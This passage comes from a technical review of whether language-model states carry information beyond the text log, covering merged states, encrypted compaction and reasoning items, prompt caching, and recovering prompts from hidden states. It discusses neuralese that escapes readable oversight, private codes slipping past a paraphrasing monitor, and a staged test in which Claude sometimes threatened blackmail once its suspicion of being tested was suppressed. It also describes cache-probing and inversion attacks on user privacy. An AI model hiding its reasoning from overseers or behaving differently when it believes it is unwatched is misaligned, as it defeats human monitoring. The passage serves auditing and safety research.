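The formula is only approximate for a complete model, because each layer's input is the output of the layer below, and that output would have been different if the model had processed the first passage beforehand. Pióro and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 news texts, each split into three 100-token chunks. The model predicted the third chunk better from states joined with this formula than from averaged states or from the second chunk alone. It did better still after processing the first two chunks in order.

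Further training can make states easier to merge. *Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models* (2025) describes a version of Mamba-2 that encodes documents separately, saves their states and pools them when a question arrives. After full fine-tuning for this purpose, it often matched or beat a model that read the documents together. Averaging the KV caches of Llama 3 8B in a similar way worked poorly. Both studies merged states from examples or documents, not from a user's successive conversations.

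### Recall after the original statement is gone

In *State Soup*, a program outside the model chose and merged saved states. Another way to test persistence is to carry a state through many separate runs without showing the model the original text again. *Beyond Episodic AI* (Chae, 2026) did this with the Cognitive Field Network, which is a small transformer with about 77 million weights, not a state-space model. At the end of each run, or cycle, the network keeps the final hidden state of every token, and every layer can attend to these states in the next cycle. The new cycle's hidden states then replace them, so old information survives only if the model copies it forward, as in the Recurrent Memory Transformer.

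In the first test, the model read up to 16 made-up facts, each linking a name to an attribute. The program removed the text, kept the hidden states and asked about one fact in the next cycle. Chae compared three conditions with the same question:

- With the correct hidden states, the model answered 99.8% of questions correctly when it had read 16 facts.
- With hidden states from an unrelated set of facts, it answered 1.4%.
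- With no hidden states from the previous cycle, it answered 1.9%.

The condition with unrelated hidden states is a control that Jeong's tests lacked. Hidden states from the wrong facts gave no benefit, so the correct answers must have depended on the content of the matching hidden states.

The second test added cycles of unrelated text between the fact and the question. Chae had trained the model to recall a fact eight cycles later. An answer counted as correct if the model predicted every token in it when given the correct preceding tokens.

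| Cycles between fact and question | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100 |
| 12 | about 99.9 |
| 16 | about 95 |
| 20 | about 74 |
| 24 | about 45 |
| 32 | about 18 |

The model could therefore retain facts for longer than training required. Versions trained to recall facts over shorter distances forgot them sooner. The advantage of the correct hidden states over unrelated ones halved after about 1.5 cycles in models trained on a distance of one, 4.6 for two, 11.6 for four and 23 for eight. How long a memory lasts thus depends on training as well as architecture.

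In another experiment, the program repeated the original statement to the model at regular intervals. Recall recovered each time and then declined. A close paraphrase restored much less recall, which suggests that the memory was tied to particular wording.

This result is unusually clear evidence that hidden states alone can carry facts from one run to another. But the model learned this specific task from artificial examples, and the cycles contained little that competed with the facts it had to remember. Remembering facts from a person's conversations over 32 days would be much harder.

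### From log to state, and back

An operator who has the model's weights and starting state can recompute a recurrent state, apart from rounding differences, by replaying the complete text log. For Memory Caching, the operator also needs the segment boundaries. Recomputing a merged state requires a record of which states were merged and how each was weighted. An average of two states may be one the model would never reach by reading text, in which case no single log could reproduce it.

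In general, the input history cannot be reconstructed from the final state alone. For example, suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0 and halves at each step before the new input is added. The inputs 2 and then 1 give 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, and the inputs 4 and then 0 give 0.5 × 4 + 0 = 2. Someone who has only the final state cannot tell which pair produced it. With a full-size state, an auditor may still be able to recover some facts, but not a unique history.

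A match between a replayed state and a stored one therefore doesn't prove that the log is complete. If the effect of an early message has faded below the precision of the stored numbers, replaying the log will produce the same state with or without that message. An ordinary KV cache has at least one entry for each token, so an auditor can compare its length with the log's, but a recurrent state doesn't show how many tokens the model has read.

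A recurrent state can also hold a rule that is not stated in the log. In *State Soup*, the examples for the opposites task are pairs such as "flawed" and "perfect", with no instruction to give the opposite. A person reading these pairs would soon see the rule, but a search of the log for it would find nothing. Once the program has loaded the saved state, the model can apply the rule to a new word without the pairs in its input.

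## Choices and inferences that were never written down

A saved state may contain things that even a complete log doesn't, such as a guess about the user, a plan for a later reply or a number that the model picked but did not output. Replaying the log recovers a guess or plan that follows from the text and the weights. It may not recover a number picked at random, because the same text could have led to a different number. However, an ordinary language model draws at random only when it selects a token, and the log records every token, so its hidden states can't contain a random choice that isn't in the log.

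### Bits in a token and bits in a vector

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

That is nearly 4,000 times as many, so a model that passes on vectors could in principle carry forward far more than one that writes words.

An ordinary transformer already passes some vectors forward, because later tokens attend to the keys and values of earlier ones. But this information only moves up through the layers. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a token. If a calculation has more consecutive steps than the model has layers, the model has to write some intermediate results as text.

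A model can't use all 65,536 bits. Ordinary text produces only a tiny share of the possible bit patterns, and many patterns differ only in final digits that rounding can change. In the capacity study of memory tokens, one vector of this size held about 4,900 usable bits, or 7% of the total, after thousands of optimisation steps.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) suggests a much smaller figure for what a model can readily put into words. The paper reports a set of internal patterns in Claude models, each linked to a word, with only a few dozen active at a time. Choosing 36 words from a vocabulary of 100,000, in no particular order, takes about 460 bits. This rough estimate ignores how strongly each pattern is active and leaves out the rest of the hidden state, which accounts for over 90% of the activity and supports skills such as fluent grammar. Still, 460 bits is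 as much as 28 freely chosen tokens can carry, and none of it has to appear in the output.

### The argument over neuralese

On AI safety forums, "neuralese" means vectors that a model uses instead of words to reason or remember. Contributors argue that neuralese could make models more capable but would remove a record that people can read. Researchers can now follow much of a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer. With neuralese, they would have to ask the model to translate its own vectors or rely on tools that recover only part of the content.

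One forecast discussed on these forums extends the concern to long-term memory. In this forecast, bundles of vectors would replace text notes, and all the agents working for one person or company would share some of them. An auditor would then need every contributor's log, as with the shared caches in KV-Repurpose.

The same forecast explains why developers might hold back from using neuralese. When a model trains on text, it can learn to predict every word of a sentence in parallel, because the earlier words are already known. With neuralese, it has to compute each vector before the next, which slows training. According to the forecast, research will reduce this slowdown by April 2027.

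Two forum proposals would keep the text but make it carry more information. In one, the model writes several words at each step of its reasoning, then returns to one word at a time for the final answer. A small second model could read the main model's hidden state and add five tokens to the main model's one, for a total of six tokens that carry up to 100 bits. The proposal's author concedes that the longer chain of thought would be harder to read.

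In the other proposal, each layer uses 300 of its numbers to encode a word, and these words together form a memo. Another model paraphrases the memo to remove any private code, and the main model reads the paraphrase at its next step. A 32-layer model could pass on up to 530 bits this way.

Neither proposal comes with an experiment. Training a memo to resemble text on the right subject does not ensure that it states what the vectors contain. Paraphrasing the memo would block a private code only if the program also discarded the original memo's keys and values. The forecast itself warns that text can fail as a record, for instance if training rewards reasoning that merely looks good.

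### A number that no model was holding

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can hold a choice they have not written down. It covers 17 models from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the newest from April 2025.

In the number-guessing game, the program told a model to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without revealing it. It then inserted a fixed reply in which the model claimed to have done so, and asked whether the number was i. The researchers ran each of the ten questions 200 times, always in a separate conversation. If a model settles on a number before it sees the question and answers honestly, the chances of a "yes" must add up to one:

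Σᵢ P(yes | "Is it i?") = 1

This holds even if the model picks a different number in each run. The total was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, seven of which never answered "yes". It was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 1.195 for Llama-3.1-405B.

A total near one doesn't show that a model kept a number, because the total changes with the range. The same version of GPT-4o had a total of 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, 2.025 for 1 to 9 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. With ten numbers, it said "yes" to seven in 60.5% of runs, and it also favoured 17 and 37 in longer ranges. Huang and colleagues compare this to the human habit of naming seven when asked for a random digit.

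In the Yes-No game, a model is prompted to think of an object and then answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. After each answer, a program checks whether any of 60 objects still fits all the answers so far. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after an average of 41 questions. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of its games and averaged 75 questions.

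Huang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the lack of a stored object, but their control weakens this explanation. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when the program named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings. Much of the difficulty must therefore lie in making 250 comparisons without an error.

The last experiment uses a magic trick. The model is told to think of four numbers, such as 2, 5, 3 and 7, and repeat them to make eight. It must then move numbers around, set one aside and remove others as instructed, without writing any of them down. Finally, it names the last number left and the one set aside, which match if it has followed the steps correctly. Each model had 150 attempts. Of the 11 models scored on answering directly, nine gave matching numbers in under 6% of attempts, and the best, Llama-3.1-405B, did so in 26%.

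Models that could write out their reasoning did much better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time and o3-mini in 96.7% of attempts, because the numbers were now in the text. Some successes may have been luck, since about two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved a seven. A model that recognised the trick could also pass by naming any number twice, without keeping a hidden sequence.

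Huang and colleagues conclude that current language models don't keep a choice they haven't stated. On their account, a model told to think of a number works out a plausible answer only when it is asked about the number.

### How far the result reaches

The number-guessing game could not have detected a randomly chosen number, because nothing random happened before the question. Every run began with the same text, so the hidden states were the same apart from rounding. The conversations shared no cache, but sharing one would have made no difference. A model could have held a number only if the text and weights determined it, for example by always settling on seven. The low totals show that most of the models had no such default, but not that a model would lose a choice once it had made one.

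*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested these two situations separately on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In the first version, the prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later, the models spread their answers across the options. In a second version, the prompt told the model that its secret choice was number 8, and the model later assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. In a third, the model drew a choice at random and the program added it to the conversation. The model then kept to that choice in about 99% of cases. Both models can therefore retain a secret, but they did so only when it was in the conversation log.

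The same distinction applies to a game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which target it had chosen. GPT-4o changed its answer in 43% of turns when the targets were numbers. Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in a hidden belief. Shkolnikov found similar changes when no choice existed, and almost none once the prompt contained a choice.

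The models in these tests were not trained to keep such a choice, and training can help. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B to keep the probabilities it gave at the first check, the share of turns in which it changed its answer fell from 37% to 14%. It still changed its answer at least once in 95% of games.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, give a proof that a model with access only to the public conversation can't keep a secret word consistently. Suppose that the words "cat" and "car" both fit the conversation H so far, and the player guesses the letter T. The correct reply depends on the secret, but the model draws its reply from

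π(reply | H, "T")

which is the same distribution in both cases.

The limit proved in the paper applies only when the secret has to vary between games with identical text, a condition the paper does not state. Without it, a model could use "cat" in every game and answer each guess correctly from the public text alone, and the player would still not know the word.

With that condition, the limit also applies to KV caches, RMT memory tokens and recurrent states whenever the log determines their contents. Huang and colleagues suggest testing state-space models. These might hold a default more reliably, but they face the same limit. MemoryLLM could in principle avoid it, because its random deletions leave different states after identical conversations. Nobody seems to have tested whether such differences can determine a choice that the model then keeps.

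Baldelli and colleagues propose a private notebook in ordinary text, which the program feeds back to the model at each turn, and they report that it restores consistency. Keeping all of the model's hidden reasoning also works in principle, but the text soon becomes very long. Standard chat services discard that reasoning between turns, and Baldelli and colleagues documented the Hangman failure in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with models from late 2025. The notebook doesn't appear in the player's copy of the conversation, but it does appear in a complete log, because the model wrote it as text.

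### Unstated content within one conversation

Inferences and plans don't need a random draw, and there is good evidence that models form them without writing them down. Anthropic asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but patterns linked to the words "nine" and then "seven" became active in successive layers. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, the planned rhyme was already active at the start of the line, and replacing it with another word changed the whole line. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested, when told to think about a word while writing an unrelated sentence, represented that word internally.

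Another test asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before the answer, and when the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude named rugby. This shows that the pattern caused the answer, but not that Claude had settled on a sport several turns earlier, because the researchers measured the pattern immediately before the reply.

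Some of the unstated content concerned the user or the situation. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medication without seeming to realise the danger, the pattern for "WARNING" became active while Claude was still reading the message. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive. The patterns for "fake" and "fictional" became active before it wrote anything, and it did not threaten blackmail. When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, it sometimes did, so an unstated suspicion of being in a test can change what a model does.

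These are Anthropic's findings about its own models. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, adds that the basic method identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it misses many others.

All of this happened within one context. A KV cache saved and loaded in a later session would probably retain traces of such inferences, as the cached decision in Li's order-handling test suggests. Anthropic did not test this.

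### Training models to reason in vectors

Some researchers train models to keep intermediate results in vectors on purpose. Chain of Continuous Thought, or CoCoNuT, is a form of the neuralese that the forum posts describe. During its reasoning, the model doesn't choose a word at each step. It takes its last hidden state and uses it as the next input. Farhan and Chaudhary (2026), in *Why Limit the Residual Stream to Layers and Not Tokens?*, argue that such a model loses earlier results as new hidden states replace old ones. Their method, AGCLR, adds a memory vector c that lasts through all the reasoning steps:

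h′ₜ = (1 − fₜ) ⊙ hₜ + rₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁

cₜ = LayerNorm(cₜ₋₁ + wₜ ⊙ h′ₜ)

hₜ is the hidden state, and h′ₜ is the vector the model uses as its next input. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and LayerNorm rescales the result. The model computes three gates from hₜ, each with entries between zero and one. The forget gate f reduces the current hidden state, the read gate r brings in old memory, and the write gate w controls what enters the memory. If one entry of hₜ is 2 and the matching entry of the old memory c is 1, with f = 0.25, r = 0.5 and w = 0.2, then that entry of h′ₜ is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the new memory entry is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 before rescaling.

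Farhan and Chaudhary trained GPT-2 on school math problems (GSM8K), questions that require facts from several passages (HotpotQA), and logic puzzles about connected concepts (ProsQA). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Form of reasoning | GSM8K | HotpotQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written out in words | 40.6 | 11.0 | 55.0 |
| CoCoNuT | 31.4 | 10.4 | 92.0 |
| AGCLR | 34.0 | 14.0 | 96.0 |

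The gains over CoCoNuT are small. On HotpotQA, the difference is 18 of 500 questions, and each result comes from one training run. When the model stopped writing to its memory after the second step, it still scored 13.2% on HotpotQA, so most of the useful content was written by then. Without the write gate, it scored 8.8%.

Farhan and Chaudhary compared the memory with the vectors of ordinary words to see what it contained. For a question about who founded Manor Township in Pennsylvania, the memory closely resembled the vectors for "Penn" and "William". AGCLR answered "William Penn", while CoCoNuT answered "Henry David Thoreau". A log would contain the question and the answer but none of the steps between them. However, the name may already have been written in the input, because HotpotQA supplies passages with its questions.

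The Implicit Memory Module, which Orlicki (2025), in *Beyond Words*, added to a small GPT model, has several memory slots instead of one vector. A learned function turns a hidden state into a summary and writes it to a slot. The model reads by comparing a query q with every slot:

r = Σᵢ αᵢM[i], where α = softmax(Mqᵀ)

In tests on Shakespeare's text, the module lowered the final training loss by 35% to 57%. Training loss measures how well the model fits its training text, so the reduction may partly reflect memorisation and doesn't show better reasoning.

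Orlicki also proposes, but did not build, an optional decoder to make the memory readable. This small transformer would turn the retrieved vector r into a written chain of thought when someone evaluates the model or needs to interpret its memory, and would otherwise stay off. It would learn from examples of written reasoning or from automatically generated explanations, and such training could reward a plausible account even if the memory contained something else.

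Neither system carries its memory from one episode to another. AGCLR sets c to zero at the start of every forward call, and the Implicit Memory Module clears its slots at the start of every forward pass. Orlicki clears the slots to keep earlier inputs from contaminating the current one.

### The missing test across episodes

*Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes other latent memories that last longer, passing between agents or from one interaction step to the next. But no published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a state saved from one episode and loaded in another contains information that isn't written in the log.

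*FocusMem* (2026) comes closest. It studies agents that operate graphical interfaces. A frozen model receives a fixed block of latent memory, without the original screenshots or list of actions, and has to describe in words what the memory contains, such as the task, the visible facts and the progress so far. These descriptions cover things the agent saw or did, which a full record of the episode already contains.

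A direct test could use the reader of Portuguese from the first section. Researchers would prepare two sets of conversations, neither stating that she reads the language and only one implying it. They would save the state from each set, load each state into a new session and see whether the model quotes Portuguese to her untranslated. As in Chae's experiment, a state from an unrelated user would serve as a control. Success would show that the state carried either the evidence or the conclusion, but not which. To find out, the researchers would have to look for the conclusion in the saved vectors before the new session began and check whether removing it changed the model's behaviour.

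## State carried between contexts in commercial services

OpenAI and Google encrypt some of the state a model needs to continue a task and return it as strings, which the developer's program stores and sends back with the next request. Developers can't read these strings, but that isn't evidence that they contain latent vectors, because encrypted text would be unreadable too.

### Encrypted text and latent vectors

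Ordinary web encryption protects text in transit between customer and provider, and both can read it on arrival. A provider can also encrypt text with a key it doesn't share, so the customer holds a string that only the provider can decrypt and read. Latent vectors stay unreadable even after decryption. A provider can encrypt vectors as easily as text, and a customer who has only the encrypted string can't tell which it contains.

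### OpenAI's compaction procedure

Compaction replaces a long conversation with a shorter version so that the model can keep working. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the shorter version was at first ordinary text. The user typed a command, the model wrote a summary, and Codex continued from that summary (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

OpenAI has since moved this job to its servers. In the procedure that OpenAI documented in November 2026, compaction works as follows:

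1. The developer's program sends the whole conversation, including the model's tool calls (requests to run a command, for example) and their results. All of this must still fit in the model's context window.
2. The server returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted compaction item.
3. The program puts the entire list, unchanged, at the start of its next request and adds the user's new message.

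According to *Compact conversation*, OpenAI's reference page for this function, the list consists of all the user's messages followed by a single compaction item. Participants in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, quote an older version of the documentation, in which the user's messages stay word for word and the compaction item, which is encrypted, replaces the model's messages, the tool calls and results, and any encrypted reasoning. One developer asked the model about information that survived only in the encrypted item and reported a completely accurate answer.

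Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads twelve files, tries two repairs and explains why the second one works. After compaction, the context still contains the user's full request, but whatever remains of the agent's work is in the encrypted item.

The server can also compact a conversation automatically once it passes a set length, which is 200,000 tokens in OpenAI's example. The program may then delete everything before the newest compaction item, including the user's messages. If it does, the item must also carry whatever the model still needs from those messages.

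Bolin explains that OpenAI's server decrypts encrypted reasoning when the program sends it back, and that for customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. Compaction items presumably work the same way, since the model can't use one until the server has decrypted it.

### Clues to what the item contains

It is unclear from OpenAI's documentation whether the item contains text, vectors or both. According to the April 2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Compaction*, the item "carries forward key prior state and reasoning" and is "not intended to be human-interpretable". Bolin writes that it preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Taken literally, that would mean saved vectors, but an engineer might also use the phrase loosely for a good summary. By November, some passages of the guide called the result "the summary",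 a word the April version did not use.

At least part of the encrypted item is probably text. Developers can add a tool mid-conversation by sending its name, description and input format. Automatic compaction saves these definitions inside the item, and they survive repeated compaction. The server can later restore a tool called "lookup_ticket", and it rejects requests for unavailable functions. This requires exact names, which are easier to store as text than as approximate vectors. The rest of the conversation could be in another form.

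The example on the reference page also suggests that the carried state is text. Compacting a 139-token conversation used 438 output tokens, 64 of them for reasoning. A model produces output tokens when it writes a summary, although OpenAI could also bill for vectors in tokens. The example may not be typical, since compaction used more tokens than the conversation contained.

The opening characters of the example item match Fernet, a standard format for encrypted data that begins with a timestamp. The decoded timestamp matches, to the second, the creation time the example gives for the server's response. The encrypted reasoning item in Bolin's article begins the same way. Fernet can hold any kind of data, so the match doesn't identify the contents.

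*Compaction encrypted content too long 400 error*, a developer report by LoGic142, describes a compaction item of 17.6 million characters, which the server rejected because the limit is about 10.5 million. In Fernet's encoding, an item that long would contain about 13 MB of data. That is enough for nearly three million tokens of plain text, far too much for a summary, or about 1,600 hidden states of the size used in Llama-3.1-8B. The report gives no cause, and images or duplicated data could also explain the size.

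Even if the item contains only text, the customer can't reproduce it from their log. The model probably samples the words of a summary at random, as it does in ordinary output, so compacting the same conversation again could give a different summary. The customer has the summary only in encrypted form, so developers who want a readable record have to keep the original conversation, even after the program no longer needs to send it.

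### Summaries in Claude

According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, Claude summarizes the conversation once it exceeds a set length, and the server returns the summary in a compaction block. On later requests, the server drops all messages before that block. The feature's identifier is dated 12 January 2026. AWS's *Compaction* describes the same steps for Claude models on Amazon's cloud.

In a second version, the developer's program can request the summary at any time and replaces the summarised messages with the returned block. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends this version where it is available and lists both versions as beta features.

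By this account, Claude carries text into the next context in the form of a summary. However, automatic summarization removes everything else, including the user's earlier messages. If a user asked for a report of "no more than 400 words, excluding the appendix" and the summary mentions only a short report, Claude no longer has the exact instruction.

### Encrypted reasoning between requests

OpenAI's reasoning models generate reasoning tokens before they answer, and OpenAI does not show customers the raw tokens. The model may still need them later, for example to continue after a tool returns its result. According to the November 2026 guide, OpenAI therefore returns "encrypted reasoning tokens" when it isn't storing the conversation, and the customer's program saves them and includes them in its next request. Customers can also ask for a readable summary of the reasoning.

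The word "tokens" suggests that the encrypted reasoning items are text. So does the fact that the GPT-5.6 models Sol, Terra and Luna can reuse one another's reasoning, since a KV cache normally works only with the model that computed it. If the items are text, OpenAI can decrypt and read them, and they are missing only from the customer's readable log.

The amount of reasoning carried forward has increased. Models released before GPT-5.6 by default ignored reasoning from earlier turns, whereas the GPT-5.6 models by default use whatever is available. OpenAI's server leaves out a reasoning item in several cases, partly to make it harder to train competing models on the reasoning:

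- The program has switched to another model family, or to a less capable model in the same family.
- The item comes from another organisation.
- With GPT-6.2 and later models, the request has a different user identifier from the one that produced the item.
- With GPT-6.2 and later models, the program has inserted or edited something earlier in the conversation.

Deleting a whole message without editing the others does not make the server remove later reasoning. If a user mentions a home address and the developer deletes that message, reasoning that the model produced after reading it may still contain the address, and the program may keep sending that reasoning back. The model can then use information that is missing from the visible conversation, as happens when session-held caches no longer match the transcript. Because the developer can't search the encrypted reasoning for the address,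 it is safest to delete all reasoning that followed the message.

Google's Gemini models use a similar method, preserving the reasoning state from one turn to the next with thought signatures. Google's *Thought signatures* defines these as "encrypted representations of the model's internal thought process", without specifying whether the representations are text or vectors. The *Thought Signatures* page of the Gemini API guide instructs developers to return them exactly as received. If a required signature is missing during a tool call, Gemini 3 models reject the request, even at the lowest thinking level.

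Developers can keep Claude's recent thinking for continuity or clear thinking from earlier turns, according to Anthropic's *Context editing*. Anyone who runs a model from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model family, can read its full chain of thought as text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises against showing it to end users, but an operator can log all of it.

### Prompt caching

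Prompt caching carries vectors from one request to another. In its November 2026 guide, OpenAI says that the cache stores arrays of keys and values, not the tokens themselves. The server finds a saved cache by matching text from the start of the request, as LMCache does.

OpenAI's server can reuse state from an earlier request only for the opening text that is identical in both requests. This text includes, in order, OpenAI's hidden instructions, the tool definitions, the developer's instructions and the conversation. A timestamp in the first line of the developer's instructions therefore prevents the server from reusing anything after it. For GPT-5.6 and later models, the shared text must be at least 1,024 tokens long, not counting the hidden instructions.

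These caches last longer than they used to. When OpenAI announced the feature, it said it always removed a cache within an hour of its last use. For GPT-5.6 and later models, developers can choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours, and OpenAI keeps caches for at most 24 hours. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its cloud, also keeps caches for up to 24 hours and moves them from GPU memory to attached storage when the memory is full.

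When a person continues a long conversation the next morning, the model may compute its answers partly from vectors saved the night before. If those vectors are lost, the model can recompute them from the text without losing information, as with other caches matched by text, but this takes time and money. At the usual prices for a 30-minute cache, processing the same opening text ten times costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times as much without caching.

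Someone who sends guessed prompts and watches for cache hits may learn whether another person's matching prompt was processed recently. OpenAI does not share caches between organisations, and it suggests that developers give each customer a separate cache key to prevent such probing. Developers can't clear a cache by hand, so the vectors for a deleted message can remain for up to a day, although only a request that begins with the same text can use them.

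### Stored conversations and saved local sessions

A developer can also store the conversation on OpenAI's servers. In its late-2026 guide to conversation state, OpenAI describes conversation objects that a program can reuse across sessions, devices and jobs. They hold messages, tool calls, tool results and other data. OpenAI saves individual responses for 30 days by default, but this limit does not apply to items in a conversation object. Even when a program sends only a reference to an earlier response, OpenAI charges for all previous tokens as input. This is consistent with the model working from the stored history, with or without a prompt cache, rather than from a small state that replaces it.

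Memory features in consumer assistants are easier to inspect when they store readable text. ChatGPT's saved memories, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, are short notes that users can view and delete. In 2025, Anthropic added a memory summary to Claude that users can read and edit. Such notes can be wrong or incomplete, but a user who finds "vegetarian" among them can see why the assistant stopped suggesting meat.

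People who run open models on their own computers can save the vectors themselves. For example, llama.cpp can write a session's KV cache to a file and reload it after a restart. For models with recurrent layers, it can save the recurrent state too. Corbenic AI's package, which Schelpe tested with 50 million tokens, is a commercial product of this kind. Users can check a saved session by replaying the log, since they have the weights.

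### Learned latent memory between users' sessions

A local cache file and a prompt cache both store what an ordinary model computes while reading. Unlike Metis and the Recurrent Memory Transformer, neither requires the model to learn what to write for later use. OpenAI's guides to compaction, reasoning, prompt caching and conversation state do not describe a learned latent memory that persists across a user's sessions.

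The form of OpenAI's compaction item is still unknown, so it may or may not provide latent memory between sessions. A developer can save an item when a session ends and send it back in a later one, provided that OpenAI still accepts it. If the item contains vectors that the model has learned to write, this is already latent memory between sessions. If it contains only text, OpenAI could settle the question by decrypting an item and publishing it.

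## Recovering the content of a stored state

An inspector may have a saved state without the text that produced it, or may have the complete log and want to find out what the model inferred from it. If the state includes a vector for every token, researchers can recover the input text exactly. Recovering text from a compressed memory is much harder, and no method reliably recovers conclusions that are absent from the text.

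### Why different texts give different hidden states

Several operations inside a transformer lose information on their own. Rescaling a vector, for example, discards its original length. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a complete left-to-right transformer is still injective, meaning that it gives different prompts different hidden states, except in cases that have probability zero.

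Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. For two different prompts s and s′, the proof looks at the squared distance between their states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

If h(θ) = 0, the two prompts collide, meaning that they produce the same state. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Every operation in the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The function (θ₁ − θ₂)², for instance, is zero only along a line, and a point chosen at random from the plane has probability zero of landing on that line.
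2. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts, so h isn't zero everywhere. If the prompts first differ at position i, for example, one attention head can carry the token at position i to the end. Training starts from random weights, so the probability of starting with a collision is zero.
3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten the region onto a set with no volume. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero after any fixed number of training steps.

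The theorem treats weights and hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Some prompts of more than about 3,860 tokens must share a final vector in Llama-3.1-8B if the vector has 16 bits per entry, by the same counting argument that applies to recurrent states.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about five billion pairs. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below 0.000001, and found no such pair. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the most similar states and tried every possible next token after each. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, and none collided.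 They also found no collisions after rounding the weights to eight or four bits.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

The same paper introduces SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from one layer's hidden states at every position. Each state depends only on the current token and those before it, so the prompt can be recovered one token at a time. To recover "I like reading", the inspector runs the model on possible first tokens until "I" reproduces the first stored state. The inspector then tries possible second tokens after "I" until "I like" reproduces the second state, and finds "reading" the same way.

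In the worst case, SIPIT tries every token in the vocabulary at each position in the prompt. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, that is about a million trials, whereas there are around 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. SIPIT usually needs far fewer trials because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. In a test on 100 prompts of 20 tokens, a tenth of them random strings, it recovered every token from GPT-2's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked, but took more than an hour. SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 shorter prompts from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four-bit weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

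The inspector needs the model's weights and must know which layer the states came from. The stored numbers must also be precise enough to tell candidate tokens apart. If the two closest candidates at some position give states 0.02 apart, SIPIT can tolerate any error below 0.01 there.

Nikolaou and colleagues mention a leaked KV cache as one way someone might obtain the necessary vectors. A complete cache should be especially easy to read. In the first layer, keys and values depend only on the token and its position, so an inspector could compute them in advance for the whole vocabulary and look up each token. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores hidden states is effectively storing the user's text, with the same consequences for privacy and deletion.

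SIPIT is useful to an auditor when someone has deleted or edited the log. It could recover a rejected branch that a stale cache still contains. If the log is complete, it returns only text that the auditor already has. On Li's order-handling prompts, it would recover the rule and the order status, but not the decision that the model had stored at a later line break.

### Checking a recovery without the original text

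Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, use a slower search that shows more of the intermediate steps. At each position, they start with an input vector that need not match any token and adjust it by gradient descent until the model's hidden state is close to the stored one. They then choose a token by testing the vocabulary entries nearest to the adjusted vector. They applied the method to GPT-2's last-layer states for ten-token prompts from web pages.

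| Setting | Maximum gradient steps per token | Maximum candidates per token | Prompts recovered exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 35.0 |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9 |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5 |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the larger number of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled. A separate test with 2,000 steps kept the limit at 2,000 candidates and reached about 84%, so the extra steps probably account for about half of the gain. SIPIT did better than either setting on a shared set of 100 prompts, recovering all of them at 0.65 seconds per token. The high-accuracy setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

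The study's most useful result for an auditor is a way to check a recovered prompt without seeing the original. After choosing each token, the program feeds it to the model and measures how far the resulting hidden state is from the stored one. For correctly recovered prompts, the total error stayed near 10⁻¹¹. After a wrong token, the error jumped, and by the end of the prompt it was about ten orders of magnitude larger.

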